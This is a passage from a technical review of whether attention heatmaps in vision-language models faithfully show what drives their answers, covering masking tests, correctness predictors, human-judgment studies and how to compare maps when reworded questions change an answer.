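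Few questions have a decisive region of this kind. Only 2.3% of the questions the team asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed every filter, compared with 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a medical model made from it. On the rest, the model answered wrongly or its answer didn't depend on the marked region in this way. Someone reading a heatmap in a clinic has no reason to assume that the case would pass the filters.

### Attention maps that did well

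The strongest positive result comes from *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026), which adds a special module for looking at the image, called a visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model writes a premise that it needs to check in the image. The grounder uses the premise to gather information from the image through cross-attention and returns 32 vectors. The model then writes a rationale based on these vectors, repeats the process if necessary and gives its answer. Each heatmap shows the grounder's attention for one premise.

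Training shaped this attention directly. In the final stage, the model earned a reward for each correct answer and a smaller one if the grounder's map resembled a map from a separate image-text model:

R_focus = exp(−λ D_KL(A_reference ‖ A_grounder))

For a correct answer, the reward is 1 when the two maps match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Wrong answers get no reward for their maps, so that training doesn't reinforce attention that led to errors.

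To test the maps, the team masked the image regions with the most attention and measured accuracy on V* Bench, which tests the recognition of fine visual detail. Accuracy fell by 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points, so the model's accuracy clearly depended on what was in the high-attention regions.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the training. The evidence for a question about fine detail is often small, so a random mask will usually miss it, which widens the gap on its own. The model also still receives the ordinary image tokens, and masking a region removes it from those too. Masking regions picked by an accurate object detector might therefore have caused the same drop, even though the model never used the detector's output. Repeating the masking with the original model's attention, or with a version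 trained without the map reward, would be the natural comparison. Zhu and colleagues report only that leaving out this reward lowered accuracy on V* Bench to 82.6%.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary attention would have done worse. Zhang and colleagues checked raw maps on 100 images from the same benchmark. For one group of models, they used only the layers that attend to the whole input, and the brightest image token was on the target in just 8% to 17% of images. Deleting every very bright token didn't help much, because in these models many of those tokens were on the target.

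Better localisation alone is not enough, however. In the chest X-ray audit, fine-tuning made MedGemma's maps peak on the finding far more often, but their correlation with the occlusion map stayed close to zero. One difference is that Zhu and colleagues made the grounder part of how their model produces its answer, whereas MedGemma's attention can move onto the finding without the answer depending on it.

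Hutchinson and colleagues report success with a much simpler map, the average over all layers and heads. In a deletion test on questions about charts, they found that these maps were faithful to the model's behaviour. Charts are a favourable case, since the answer to a question about one bar depends on that bar and a few labels. Charts also make the test easier to pass, because much of a chart is blank and a map that highlighted anything printed would do better than a random region. A stricter control would hide random parts of the chart that contain lines, bars or text.

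### Heads, tasks and routes to the answer

The choice of heads matters because most heads that can read the image have little effect on a given answer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) blocks selected heads from attending to the image while the model chooses which of four things a photo shows. To cancel out general damage, it subtracts the effect of the same block on a photo that shows none of the four. The selected heads scored 0.125, roughly a 12.5-point drop in the probability of the right choice. None of the controls scored above 0.025, and they included heads that attend to attention sinks, whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. A map drawn from the selected heads therefore at least shows attention that the answer depends on.

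Attention also seems more faithful when the task is to find something. In examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), models had to draw a box around a described object, and even the average attention of all heads concentrated on it. When the researchers masked the heads responsible, that concentration disappeared and the box landed in the wrong place. This is hard to reconcile with the poor agreement scores for Qwen3-VL-4B, which came from tests with the same kind of description. One possible reason is that *AnswerMap* computed its attention maps without using the model's answer, and attention may concentrate on the object only as the model writes the coordinates.

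A model can make less use of the same attention when it answers a question in words. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this evidence in the input improved the answers. This suggests that the models had located the evidence but had not fully used it.

The model may not need to attend to the image at the position that produces the answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) blocks every head at the colon before the answer from attending to the image, and the model keeps 98.5% of its answers. It must have gathered the information at earlier positions. A map from the colon could therefore look sensible and still show attention that had almost no effect on the answer.

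The same paper shows that blocking one route at a time can make two routes each look unimportant. The answer depended on information from a word naming a shape, and that information could reach the colon directly or through the words in between. The model kept 99.7% of its answers when the direct route was blocked, 90.6% when the indirect route was blocked, and only 25.3% when both were blocked.

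Image regions can be redundant in a similar way, which may explain why faithfulness varies so much between images. According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Xurui Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention is faithful on some inputs but not others, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. When one small region holds all the evidence, as with a word on a sign, it is clear which region the map should highlight, and the test gives a clear result.

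This variation also limits what we can learn about a particular map from an average score. The region picked out by attention changed 18.8% of the correct answers on TextVQA, but we can't tell from that figure which maps picked out the regions that changed them.

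## Judging from a map whether the answer is correct

People who look at an attention map often want to know whether they can trust the answer. A common rule is to trust the answer if the attention is concentrated on the right part of the image. This rule requires attention to be both concentrated and in the right place, and it can meet the first condition without the second, for example by concentrating on an irrelevant patch of background.

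### Focused attention

Mann and colleagues tested the claim about focus on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe. For each layer, they averaged the attention on the image over all heads and all words of the answer, then rescaled it to add up to 1. They computed the spatial entropy of this map with the same formula as Kang and colleagues, but used the share of each patch instead of each cluster. For a LLaVA image, the entropy ranges from 0, when one patch has all the attention, to 6.36, when all 576 patches have equal shares. They also counted clusters by keeping the patches with the most attention that together held 30% of the total, grouping those that touched, and subtracting one from the number of groups, so that a map with a single focus scores 0.

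The 3,090 test items were 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photo; 90 open-ended questions; and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. Correctness had almost no correlation with entropy (−0.012, 95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) or with the cluster count (0.001, −0.034 to 0.036). If focused attention were a sign of a correct answer, both correlations would be clearly negative.

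PaliGemma was once asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar. Its attention map had a single focus, on the dog, and was among the most concentrated 15%. The dog had a red collar, but the model answered "No". Conversely, questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, have no single region to focus on. Scattered attention often accompanied correct answers to these questions.

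These results are strong evidence against judging an answer by how sharp an ordinary averaged map looks. They provide less evidence about location, because neither measure accounts for what the bright patches show. A map with nearly all its attention on one sink would count as perfectly focused, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has strong sinks.

Attention does contain some information about whether an answer is correct. When Mann and colleagues used only the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma (a correlation of about 0.28, which is weak but not negligible) and less than 1% for the other two models. They also trained a small neural network to predict which of LLaVA's POPE answers were correct from the maps in all 32 layers, which contain 18,432 numbers per answer. The network scored a random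 correct answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.725). However, it had learned from labelled answers, and a person can't see the same pattern by looking at a heatmap.

#### The missing control

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They take this as evidence that attention is causally necessary even though its sharpness is uninformative. They don't report a comparison with hiding random patches, which Zhu and colleagues included in their masking test.

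Without that comparison, the drop shows that the models used the image, but not that they relied especially on the patches with the most attention. Masking patches at random can also greatly reduce accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, one of the models in *Seeing but Not Believing*, answered 48.4% of questions about text in photos correctly. The gains reported for images with 30% of their patches masked at random imply that its accuracy on them was below 12% before any correction. Reading text is probably more sensitive to missing patches than recognising objects, so random masking may reduce accuracy less on questions that only require recognising objects.

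In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, replacing learned attention weights with preset values, such as random noise, gave comparable or better performance on most of the datasets, which is another reason to be cautious about the word "necessary".

### Better predictors of correctness

The Reliability Probe includes several alternatives to the attention map. The table gives their AUC for predicting whether an answer to a POPE question is correct.

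| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer given | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Correct answer's lead within the layers | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the running vector | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The *lead* is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival. A technique called the logit lens measures it inside the model by multiplying the running vector at a given layer by the vocabulary matrix, as if the model stopped there. In LLaVA, the lead shows little for the first half of the layers, separates correct from incorrect answers most clearly at layer 24, and is largest at layer 31. In PaliGemma, it peaks at layer 14 of 18. For the dog with the collar, the score of "Yes" rose relative to its rival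 over the first ten layers, then lost that gain by layer 14.

Computing the lead helps find where an error arises, but it can't warn a user that a new answer is wrong, because it requires knowing the correct answer. At the last layer, a positive lead means that the model answered correctly.

*Agreement* can be measured without access to the model's internals. Mann and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times with some randomness and used the share of the most common answer as the score. If seven of ten answers are "yes", the score is 0.7. When all ten agreed, the answer was correct in 90.8% of cases. For one photo of three baseball players, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 92%. Sampling often exposes this kind of counting error because the model alternates between "Three" and "Four". The method requires generating ten answers instead of one and cannot catch an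 error that the model makes every time.

A *hidden-state probe* is a small classifier that reads the running vector h at one layer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using questions with known answers. Mann and colleagues trained on 60% of the questions, used another 20% to choose the layer, and tested on the rest. At run time, the probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer.

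The probes' high scores on POPE need some qualification. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of POPE questions correctly, so with 200 questions (a fifth of 1,000), its AUC of 0.971 is probably based on about 25 wrong answers. A probe can also score higher just by detecting which answer the model gave. Half of the POPE questions name an object that isn't in the photo. If nearly all of a model's errors were a wrong "yes", a rule that rated every "no" as more likely to be correct than any "yes" could reach an AUC of about 0.75. PaliGemma's probe scored 0.738, and the comparison doesn't include this rule as a baseline.

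The choice of probe also seems to matter a great deal. The paper reports only 0.620 for a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer, yet it recommends layer 31, which is the last layer counting from 0. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by much of the same team, describes some of the probes as small neural networks, which may explain the difference.

That paper also tested the probes on TextVQA and on VQA v2, which has general questions about photos. The probes beat the probability of the answer in only three of six comparisons. On VQA v2, the probe for LLaVA had an AUC of 0.745, against 0.559 for the probability, but for Qwen2-VL the probability was better, at 0.892 against 0.778. Anyone who wants a warning signal should therefore compare the probe with the probability on their own type of question. In the collar example, the probe flagged the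 wrong answer, but the model had given "No" a probability of only 54.6%, which was already a reason for doubt.

None of these signals shows which part of the image influenced the answer, so they can replace the map only for judging correctness.

### The right region and the wrong answer

The claim about location is harder to test because someone has to mark the relevant region. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, used TextVQA questions for which a box on the image marks the text containing the answer. They divided the attention inside that box by the average over all boxes of the same size on the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was similarly high whether the answer was right or wrong.

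*Seeing but Not Believing* (ICLR 2026) found much the same in newer models. It used images in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers, patches with evidence received more attention than others, even when the model answered incorrectly. In one example, the model attended to the right region but connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in training data.

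Attention on a region shows only that the model read from it, although the title suggests that the model recognised the evidence and then disregarded it. The region may be too small for the model to make out. When the text took up less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 39.4%, and it rose to 70.0% when Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues added an enlarged crop of the marked region. For text covering at least 5% of the image, the crop raised accuracy only from 50.7% to 57.0%. In many of these errors, therefore, the model seems to have located the region but perceived its details poorly.

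Memorised knowledge can also override what is in the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered versions of familiar things, such as flags, car logos and animals. In its examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details but still answered wrongly, which the paper attributes to memorised knowledge. Wrong answers may also arise because the value vectors at the right location carry misleading content.

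Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, found both kinds of failure when models had to describe differences between two nearly identical images. Sometimes attention missed the changed region, and sometimes it landed there but the model described the change incorrectly. A map could help a viewer notice the first kind of failure, but it would look reassuring in the second.

Attention in the wrong place might still be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. The best evidence for this is the finding in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* that more attention passes through the relevant region when the answer is correct. That finding concerns attention between image patches, whereas Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues measured attention from the position that starts the answer, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. But a difference between averages doesn't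 show how many individual errors a viewer could catch. The viewer would also have to know where the evidence is, and someone who knows that can often check the answer directly.

### Highlighting what the model attends to

If a model attends to the evidence but uses it poorly, emphasising the evidence in the image might improve the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* tests this with a method called Visual Evidence Augmentation.

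The method first finds the layers that best locate evidence, using about 100 questions with annotated regions, and keeps the top 10%. For a new image, it averages the attention from these layers. If a patch is more than ten times as bright as each of its neighbours, the method replaces its value with the neighbours' average, which should remove isolated sinks. It then blurs the map and darkens the image wherever the map is dim:

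new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 e) × old pixel

where e is the map's value at that pixel, between 0 and 1. A pixel with e = 0 keeps half its brightness, and one with e = 1 doesn't change. The model then answers the question again from the new image.

The team tested eight models on four sets of questions about text in photos, documents, receipts and infographics. The table gives the average percentage of answers that matched the correct answer exactly. (The gains come from unrounded scores.)

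| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Gain | Model that supplied the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | +11.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | +4.7 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | +4.9 | itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | +6.5 | itself |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | +4.6 | itself |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | +6.0 | itself |
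| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | +3.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | +3.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory, so the team used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for them. These models' gains, including the largest one, show that a model can benefit from another model's map. Only the Qwen and Gemma results, with gains of 4.6 to 6.5 points, are relevant to whether a model had located the evidence itself.

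Even there, the prompt changed along with the image. The new prompt told the model to "only use words from the picture", especially those in the highlighted region. This instruction may help by itself when the correct answer consists of words in the image. A simpler instruction to focus on the relevant evidence had almost no effect (between −0.6 and +0.8 points), but it did not restrict the model's wording in this way. Testing the new prompt with the original image, or with a random region highlighted, would show whether the result came from the prompt or from the highlighted region. In the similar experiment in *AnswerMap*, a random crop accounted for most of the corrections.

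Some evidence suggests that the choice of region matters, since leaving out the layer selection lowered the exact-match score from 73.4% to 71.0%. The absolute scores are less certain, because for several models the paper reports a lower score for partial word overlap than for exact matches. This is impossible under the paper's own definitions, since an exact match also has full overlap.

### Why other tests find that attention misses

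Differences in method explain much of the apparent contradiction between these findings and those of *AnswerMap*, where attention from the "best" layer ranked the place the model pointed to below chance.

How well a map locates the evidence depends on which layers it is taken from. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Seeing but Not Believing* measured how well attention ranked annotated evidence above the rest of the image. The AUC was 0.594 for the first half of the layers, 0.795 for the second half and 0.852 for the selected layers after smoothing. On Gemma 3 4B, attention from the last layer was close to chance at 0.512, while the selected layers reached 0.800. The paper calls the useful layers deep, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B they are layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32, close to the middle. *ConFoThinking* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that output coordinates for the region to inspect. Even when the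 coordinates are wrong, attention in the layers that combine image and text favours the correct region, but it can shift away from it in the late layers that produce the coordinates.

Another difference is whether the map shows absolute or relative attention. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues divide the attention for the user's question q by the attention for a general instruction q′, "Write a general description of the image":

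relative attention = A_i(q) / A_i(q′)

Suppose a sink receives a weight of 0.30 under both prompts, while a patch containing the answer receives 0.02 for the question and 0.005 for the general instruction. On the absolute map, the sink is 15 times as bright as the answer patch. On the relative map, the sink has a value of 1 and the answer patch has a value of 4. The relative map therefore shows more clearly what the question changed, but it no longer shows how much attention each patch received. A patch that matters for both prompts also won't stand out.

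The same map can look good or bad depending on the score used. A few bright sinks barely lower a map's AUC, but they can make it fail the pointing game, and a viewer who mainly notices the brightest colours would think the map was wrong.

The two papers also used different tasks. *AnswerMap* compared attention with where the model itself pointed when given a description of an object. *Seeing but Not Believing* used human annotations for questions about text, where the evidence usually occupies a small area of the image. Agreement with those annotations measures a map's plausibility to people, not its faithfulness to how the model reached its answer.

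### Whether maps help people judge answers

The most direct test is to ask people to judge a model's performance with and without the map. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) did this with an early transformer model that chose from 3,129 possible answers. Participants saw an image and a question, predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. One group also saw the model's attention map.

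The group without maps was right in 57.18% of 3,300 ratings, and the group with maps in 56.87% of 3,000. The difference is well within sampling error, so the study doesn't show that maps do harm, but any benefit must have been small. Participants who saw maps still expected a correct answer in about half of the cases where the model was wrong.

To find out why, the team compared each map with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. Participants were more likely to expect a correct answer when the map resembled the human one, but this resemblance was almost useless for predicting correctness. The average rank correlation with the human maps was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong.

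Making the maps more human-like did not solve this. A separate module trained to reproduce the human maps raised the correlation to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so the maps would look better to a viewer in both cases.

The team then added *error maps*, which highlight regions that a second module associates with mistakes. Participants who saw both an attention map and an error map judged correctly about 60% of the time whether the model was right. In one version, they recognised 60.4% of the model's failures, compared with 49.6% for the original attention maps, but slightly fewer of its successes. The second module predicted whether the model was right with about 70% accuracy, so telling participants its prediction might have helped them more than turning it into a heatmap.

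The model in this study is much weaker than current ones, and participants had to predict whether it would answer correctly instead of checking an answer in front of them. Some later studies concern written explanations instead of attention maps. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) compared 80 people who saw generated explanations with 80 who did not, and *Believing without Seeing* (2025) asked people to judge answers about images they could not see.

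A more recent study, *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), had a better outcome. It introduces a model that shows a heatmap for the question and a rectangle around its predicted answer in a document. Participants could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and could often work out the correct answer from the visual explanation alone, but they said they would still double-check answers with strong-looking evidence. These explanations are part of the model's output, not raw attention maps. Documents are also a favourable case because people can read the words in the rectangle and compare them with the answer. A bright region on an X-ray is harder to check because the viewer still has to judge whether the heart is enlarged.

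## Checking whether the map stayed the same when the answer changed

Suppose two doctors ask a vision-language model about the same chest X-ray in different words. One gets the answer that the heart is enlarged and the other that it isn't, but the two heatmaps look the same. Attention may still have contributed to the change, because two maps can look alike, and even score as almost identical, when the attention that affects the answer has moved.

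### What differed between the two runs

The possible causes of a changed answer depend on what differed between the runs. If the images contain different evidence, everything the model computes from them can differ. *Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared scans of the same patients with and without a contrast agent, which makes some tumours easier to see. The correct answer is the same for both scans, but a wrong answer on the scan without contrast may just mean the tumour was hard to see.

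Shifting an image slightly changes the pixels in almost every patch, so all the image tokens can change a little, even though a person still sees the same evidence.

In most models the image comes before the question, so the question's words can't affect the image tokens, and rewording the question leaves their keys and values the same at every layer. If a head also gives these tokens exactly the same weights under both wordings, it gets the same content from the image. The change in the answer must then come from another head, another position or the words themselves.

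Random sampling can change an answer when the input stays the same. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, two sampled answers will differ 48% of the time. The map from the last position of the prompt is identical in both runs because the model computes it before drawing the answer, so we can't infer anything from its stability here. Even if a model's sampled answers agree, its answer may still change when the question is reworded. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) make this distinction in *PSF-Med*, a study of how chest X-ray models respond to reworded questions.

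A model's answer can change between runs even with sampling off. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Gemma-4-E4B this way on two types of graphics processor, and it gave the same answer on only 421 of 538 questions. They attribute this to the processor type, in a model that runs at reduced numerical precision. Both runs in a comparison should therefore use the same hardware, and it's worth repeating each one to check that its answer is reproducible.

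### How often answers change

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) measured how small changes to the image or question affect a model's answers with sampling off. In its opening example, shifting the picture two pixels to the left changes whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identifies two monarch butterflies. Rewording the question also changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no".

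They made 27 altered copies of each image in NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about photos. Eight copies were shifted sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with the pixels pushed off one edge wrapped around to the other. Changes to the rest included cropping, padding, slight shrinking, rotation by 30 degrees and overlaid red text such as "Answer 'No'".

| Model | Shifted copies that changed the answer | Images with at least one such copy | Images affected by any of the 27 changes |
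|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 23% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 36% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 32% |

The last column overstates the effect of harmless changes because overlaid text can act as an instruction, so the shifts are a cleaner test. If each of the eight shifts had an independent 6% chance of changing the answer, at least one would change it on about 39% of images, but the observed figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 17%. The answer changes therefore cluster on certain images, where nearly three of the eight shifts change the answer on average.

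Rewording the questions had an effect of similar size. Another model wrote ten versions of each question, and on about a third of the questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer for at least one version. Two older commercial models were no steadier under shifts. On a smaller set, shifts affected 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Many answers can change while accuracy stays almost the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 27,944 shifted images. The shifts made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern with rewording in four systems that read microscope slides. Between 8% and 23% of answers changed, with no detectable change in accuracy.

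It also matters how close the model originally was to giving the other answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues stress that the probability of "yes" swung widely in the butterfly example instead of staying near 0.5. But across their questions, stability under image changes had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence, so unsure answers change more often. The margins of both runs belong next to the maps, because a much smaller effect can explain a change from +0.1 to −0.1 than one from +5 to −5.

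### Comparing two maps

Both maps have to come from the same text position, layers and heads, and be scaled the same way. When comparing two wordings of a question, the last position of the prompt is a sensible choice because the whole question precedes it in both runs. Averaging over the words of the answer is riskier because different answers contain different words. It also helps to compare the total weight on the image.

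Anyone who has shifted the image should shift one map back by the same amount before comparing the two. This correction is only approximate when the shift isn't a whole number of patches, because an object that filled one patch may now straddle two, and the map will seem to have changed for that reason alone.

The usual measure of similarity between two maps a and b is the cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ_i a_i b_i / (√(Σ_i a_i²) · √(Σ_i b_i²))

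It is 1 when the maps have the same proportions and 0 when no patch has weight in both. Because it depends on products of weights, one very bright patch can determine almost the whole result. Here is an invented example with a single attention layer, where an attention sink has no push on the margin, the heart has a push of −2 and a text label has a push of +6:

| | Sink | Heart | Text label | Margin | Answer |
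|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.04 | no |
| Second wording | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.44 | yes |

The cosine similarity between the two heatmaps is 0.8132 / 0.8168 = 0.996, and they would look the same. Without the sink, the similarity is 0.0032 / 0.0068 = 0.47. The answer changed because the amounts of attention to the heart and the label were swapped.

The next step is to remove sinks and irrelevant background, taking the same patches out of both maps. The tests based on running vectors or keys can identify the sinks. Zhao and colleagues also mask the black area around the body in medical scans and compare only positions that are valid in both images. Otherwise, a large area that is dark in every map would make any two maps more alike.

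*Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) uses the map from a general instruction as the background, like the relative maps described earlier. This background needs to be checked in the layers being used, because a nearly even one leaves little to remove. In layers 20 to 25 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general map was close to an even spread. Its KL divergence from an even spread averaged 0.147, compared with 0.812 for the map from the actual question. For comparison, on an image with 1,000 patches, a single sink with 30% of the attention would by itself give a divergence above 1.

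The sinks in Gemma-4 models can affect the answer. Vu and colleagues found the same in the models they tested, where 10% to 13% of the image tokens received 86% to 91% of the attention on the image. Reporting the similarity both with and without the sinks is therefore safer.

#### Heads that change places

Averaging can hide a change even when there are no sinks. Suppose that two heads divide their attention between the heart and the label, and that they exchange targets when the wording changes:

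| | Heart, first wording | Label, first wording | Heart, second wording | Label, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average map has a similarity of exactly 1, while each head's own map has a similarity of 0.47. The exchange can change the answer because each head has its own value vectors. If the heart has a push of +2 through head 1, the label has a push of −2 through the same head, and head 2 has no effect on the answer, the margin goes from +1.2 to −1.2.

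*V-SEAM* (2025) separated attention heads that help a model answer correctly from heads that hinder it. The top helpful heads put as much as 83.8% of their attention inside the box around the object, and the top harmful ones as little as 7.1%. These are the extremes among several models and datasets, so the typical gap is smaller. An average over both groups could stay the same while the helpful heads moved off the object and the harmful ones moved onto it.

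Researchers can avoid this by computing the similarity for each head and then examining the heads that changed most, especially those known to affect the answer. A model with 1,024 heads will always have some that changed a lot, so a few low similarities alone prove nothing. Averaging over layers or over the words of an answer can also hide exchanges. Zhao and colleagues keep the layers separate but average over heads and words, so their measure could miss an exchange between two heads in the same layer.

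A high similarity doesn't rule out attention as the cause of the changed answer either. With the pushes from the first example, moving 0.02 of the weight from the heart to the label raises the margin by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. That is enough to reverse an answer with a margin of −0.1, even if the maps are very similar.

### How similar is similar?

Attention weights are never negative, so unrelated maps usually have a cosine similarity well above 0. If the weights in both maps are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the similarity is about 0.75. It is lower if a few patches dominate each map and those patches differ between the maps. Zhao and colleagues report a similarity of roughly 0.7 for scans with different answers, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same model and settings.

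Vu and colleagues provide such baselines for another measure. They take the quarter of image tokens with the most attention in each map, then divide the number of tokens in both quarters by the number in either. Two unrelated maps would score about 14%. If the same tenth of the tokens were always in the top quarter, two otherwise unrelated maps would score about 33%, so sinks inflate this measure too.

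The tests used two small Gemma-4 models and VisionQ-Judge, a version of the larger one trained to judge images. One set of questions came from GQA. In the other, the models saw the outputs of several computer vision methods side by side and chose the best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. Each map showed attention from the answer position, averaged over heads and over layers chosen for locating evidence.

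| What changed | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B | VisionQ-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA: wording | 76% | 78% | 77% |
| GQA: question | 29% | 29% | 27% |
| GQA: image | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Judging: wording | 89% (77%) | 81% (67%) | 78% (66%) |
| Judging: criterion, taken from another question | 81% (65%) | 75% (57%) | 71% (56%) |
| Judging: image | 61% (30%) | 43% (24%) | 31% (20%) |

The figures in brackets exclude the sinks. For Gemma-4-E2B on the judging task, maps of two different images overlapped by 61%, which a reader could easily mistake for stable attention. Excluding the sinks halved that overlap.

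The GQA rows show that these maps can change with the question. A rewording left most of the top quarter in place, while a different question about the same photo moved it almost as much as a different photo did. On the judging task, even a different criterion had only a modest effect, perhaps because the model has to look at every option whichever criterion it applies. An overlap of 75% would be ordinary for two wordings of a GQA question, but on the judging task it could also come from two different criteria, so the baseline has to come from the same task as the maps being compared.

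On the judging task, the maps overlapped a good deal on average, while rewording changed 10% to 15% of the answers. But the average doesn't separate the pairs whose answers changed from the rest. For Gemma-4-E2B, an average of 89% could mean that the overlap was about 89% in both groups, or that it was 60% for the pairs whose answers changed and 94% for the others. Only in the second case would the overlap clearly indicate that an answer had changed.

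As of late 2026, no published study seems to measure how similar the attention maps are when two wordings of a question get different answers. The data are easy to collect with an open model. Rewording the same questions about the same images often produces some pairs with different answers and some with the same answer.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used this design to study the model's internal activations instead of its attention maps. In hundreds of triplets, they compared an original with one altered version that changed the answer and one that didn't. At every layer, activations moved further on average when the answer changed. The gap narrowed in the last layers for image changes, but for rewordings it narrowed and then grew again towards the end.

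The same comparison for attention would give each triplet two similarities, one between the maps for the original and the same-answer version, and one between the maps for the original and the different-answer version. If the second is consistently lower, attention tends to move when the answer changes. If the two are equal and the measure is sensitive enough to detect a different question, the map does not reflect the change. Using the same original for both pairs also removes the effect of differences between easy and hard images. The edits still need to be similar in size, because a rewording that replaces half the words may change both the map and the answer more than one that replaces a single word.

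### Cases where attention moves

Changing a question's format clearly changes the attention map. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took about 10,000 questions from GQA and had a language model write an open-ended, a yes/no and a multiple-choice version of each. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of attention inside the box around the relevant object was 19% for open-ended questions, 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. Total attention on the image was also lower for the yes/no and multiple-choice versions, and more of it went to sinks. They used attention rollout, so these shares include attention that passes through intermediate tokens and aren't comparable with shares from plain attention maps.

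Attention in the early layers looked similar across all three formats, and the differences appeared in layers 12 to 22. A comparison of only the early layers would therefore have shown stable attention. Changing the question had about three times the effect of changing only the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No".

The answers changed too. On GQA, three models that had answered an open-ended question correctly failed its yes/no or multiple-choice version more than 15% of the time. To test whether attention was responsible, Fan and colleagues scaled up the attention weights inside the object's box during the yes/no and multiple-choice runs. They used the ratio of the box's share of attention in the open-ended format to its share in the format being run. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on GQA and by 2.0 to 2.9 points on V\* Bench.

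That is good evidence that attention contributes to the errors. It doesn't support the paper's claim that attention is their "principal cause", because a gain of 1.3 points is small compared with an inconsistency of over 15%. The intervention also uses the correct box, which may help a model in any format. Increasing attention to the box in the open-ended runs would show how much of the gain depends on format.

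Fan and colleagues read the maps from the words the model produces, which might be "chair" for an open-ended question and "yes" for a yes/no question. A word that names an object tends to draw attention to that object, as in the captions and the fruit test described earlier, so the output word may also cause some of the difference between the maps. A map read from the last position of the prompt would be less affected.

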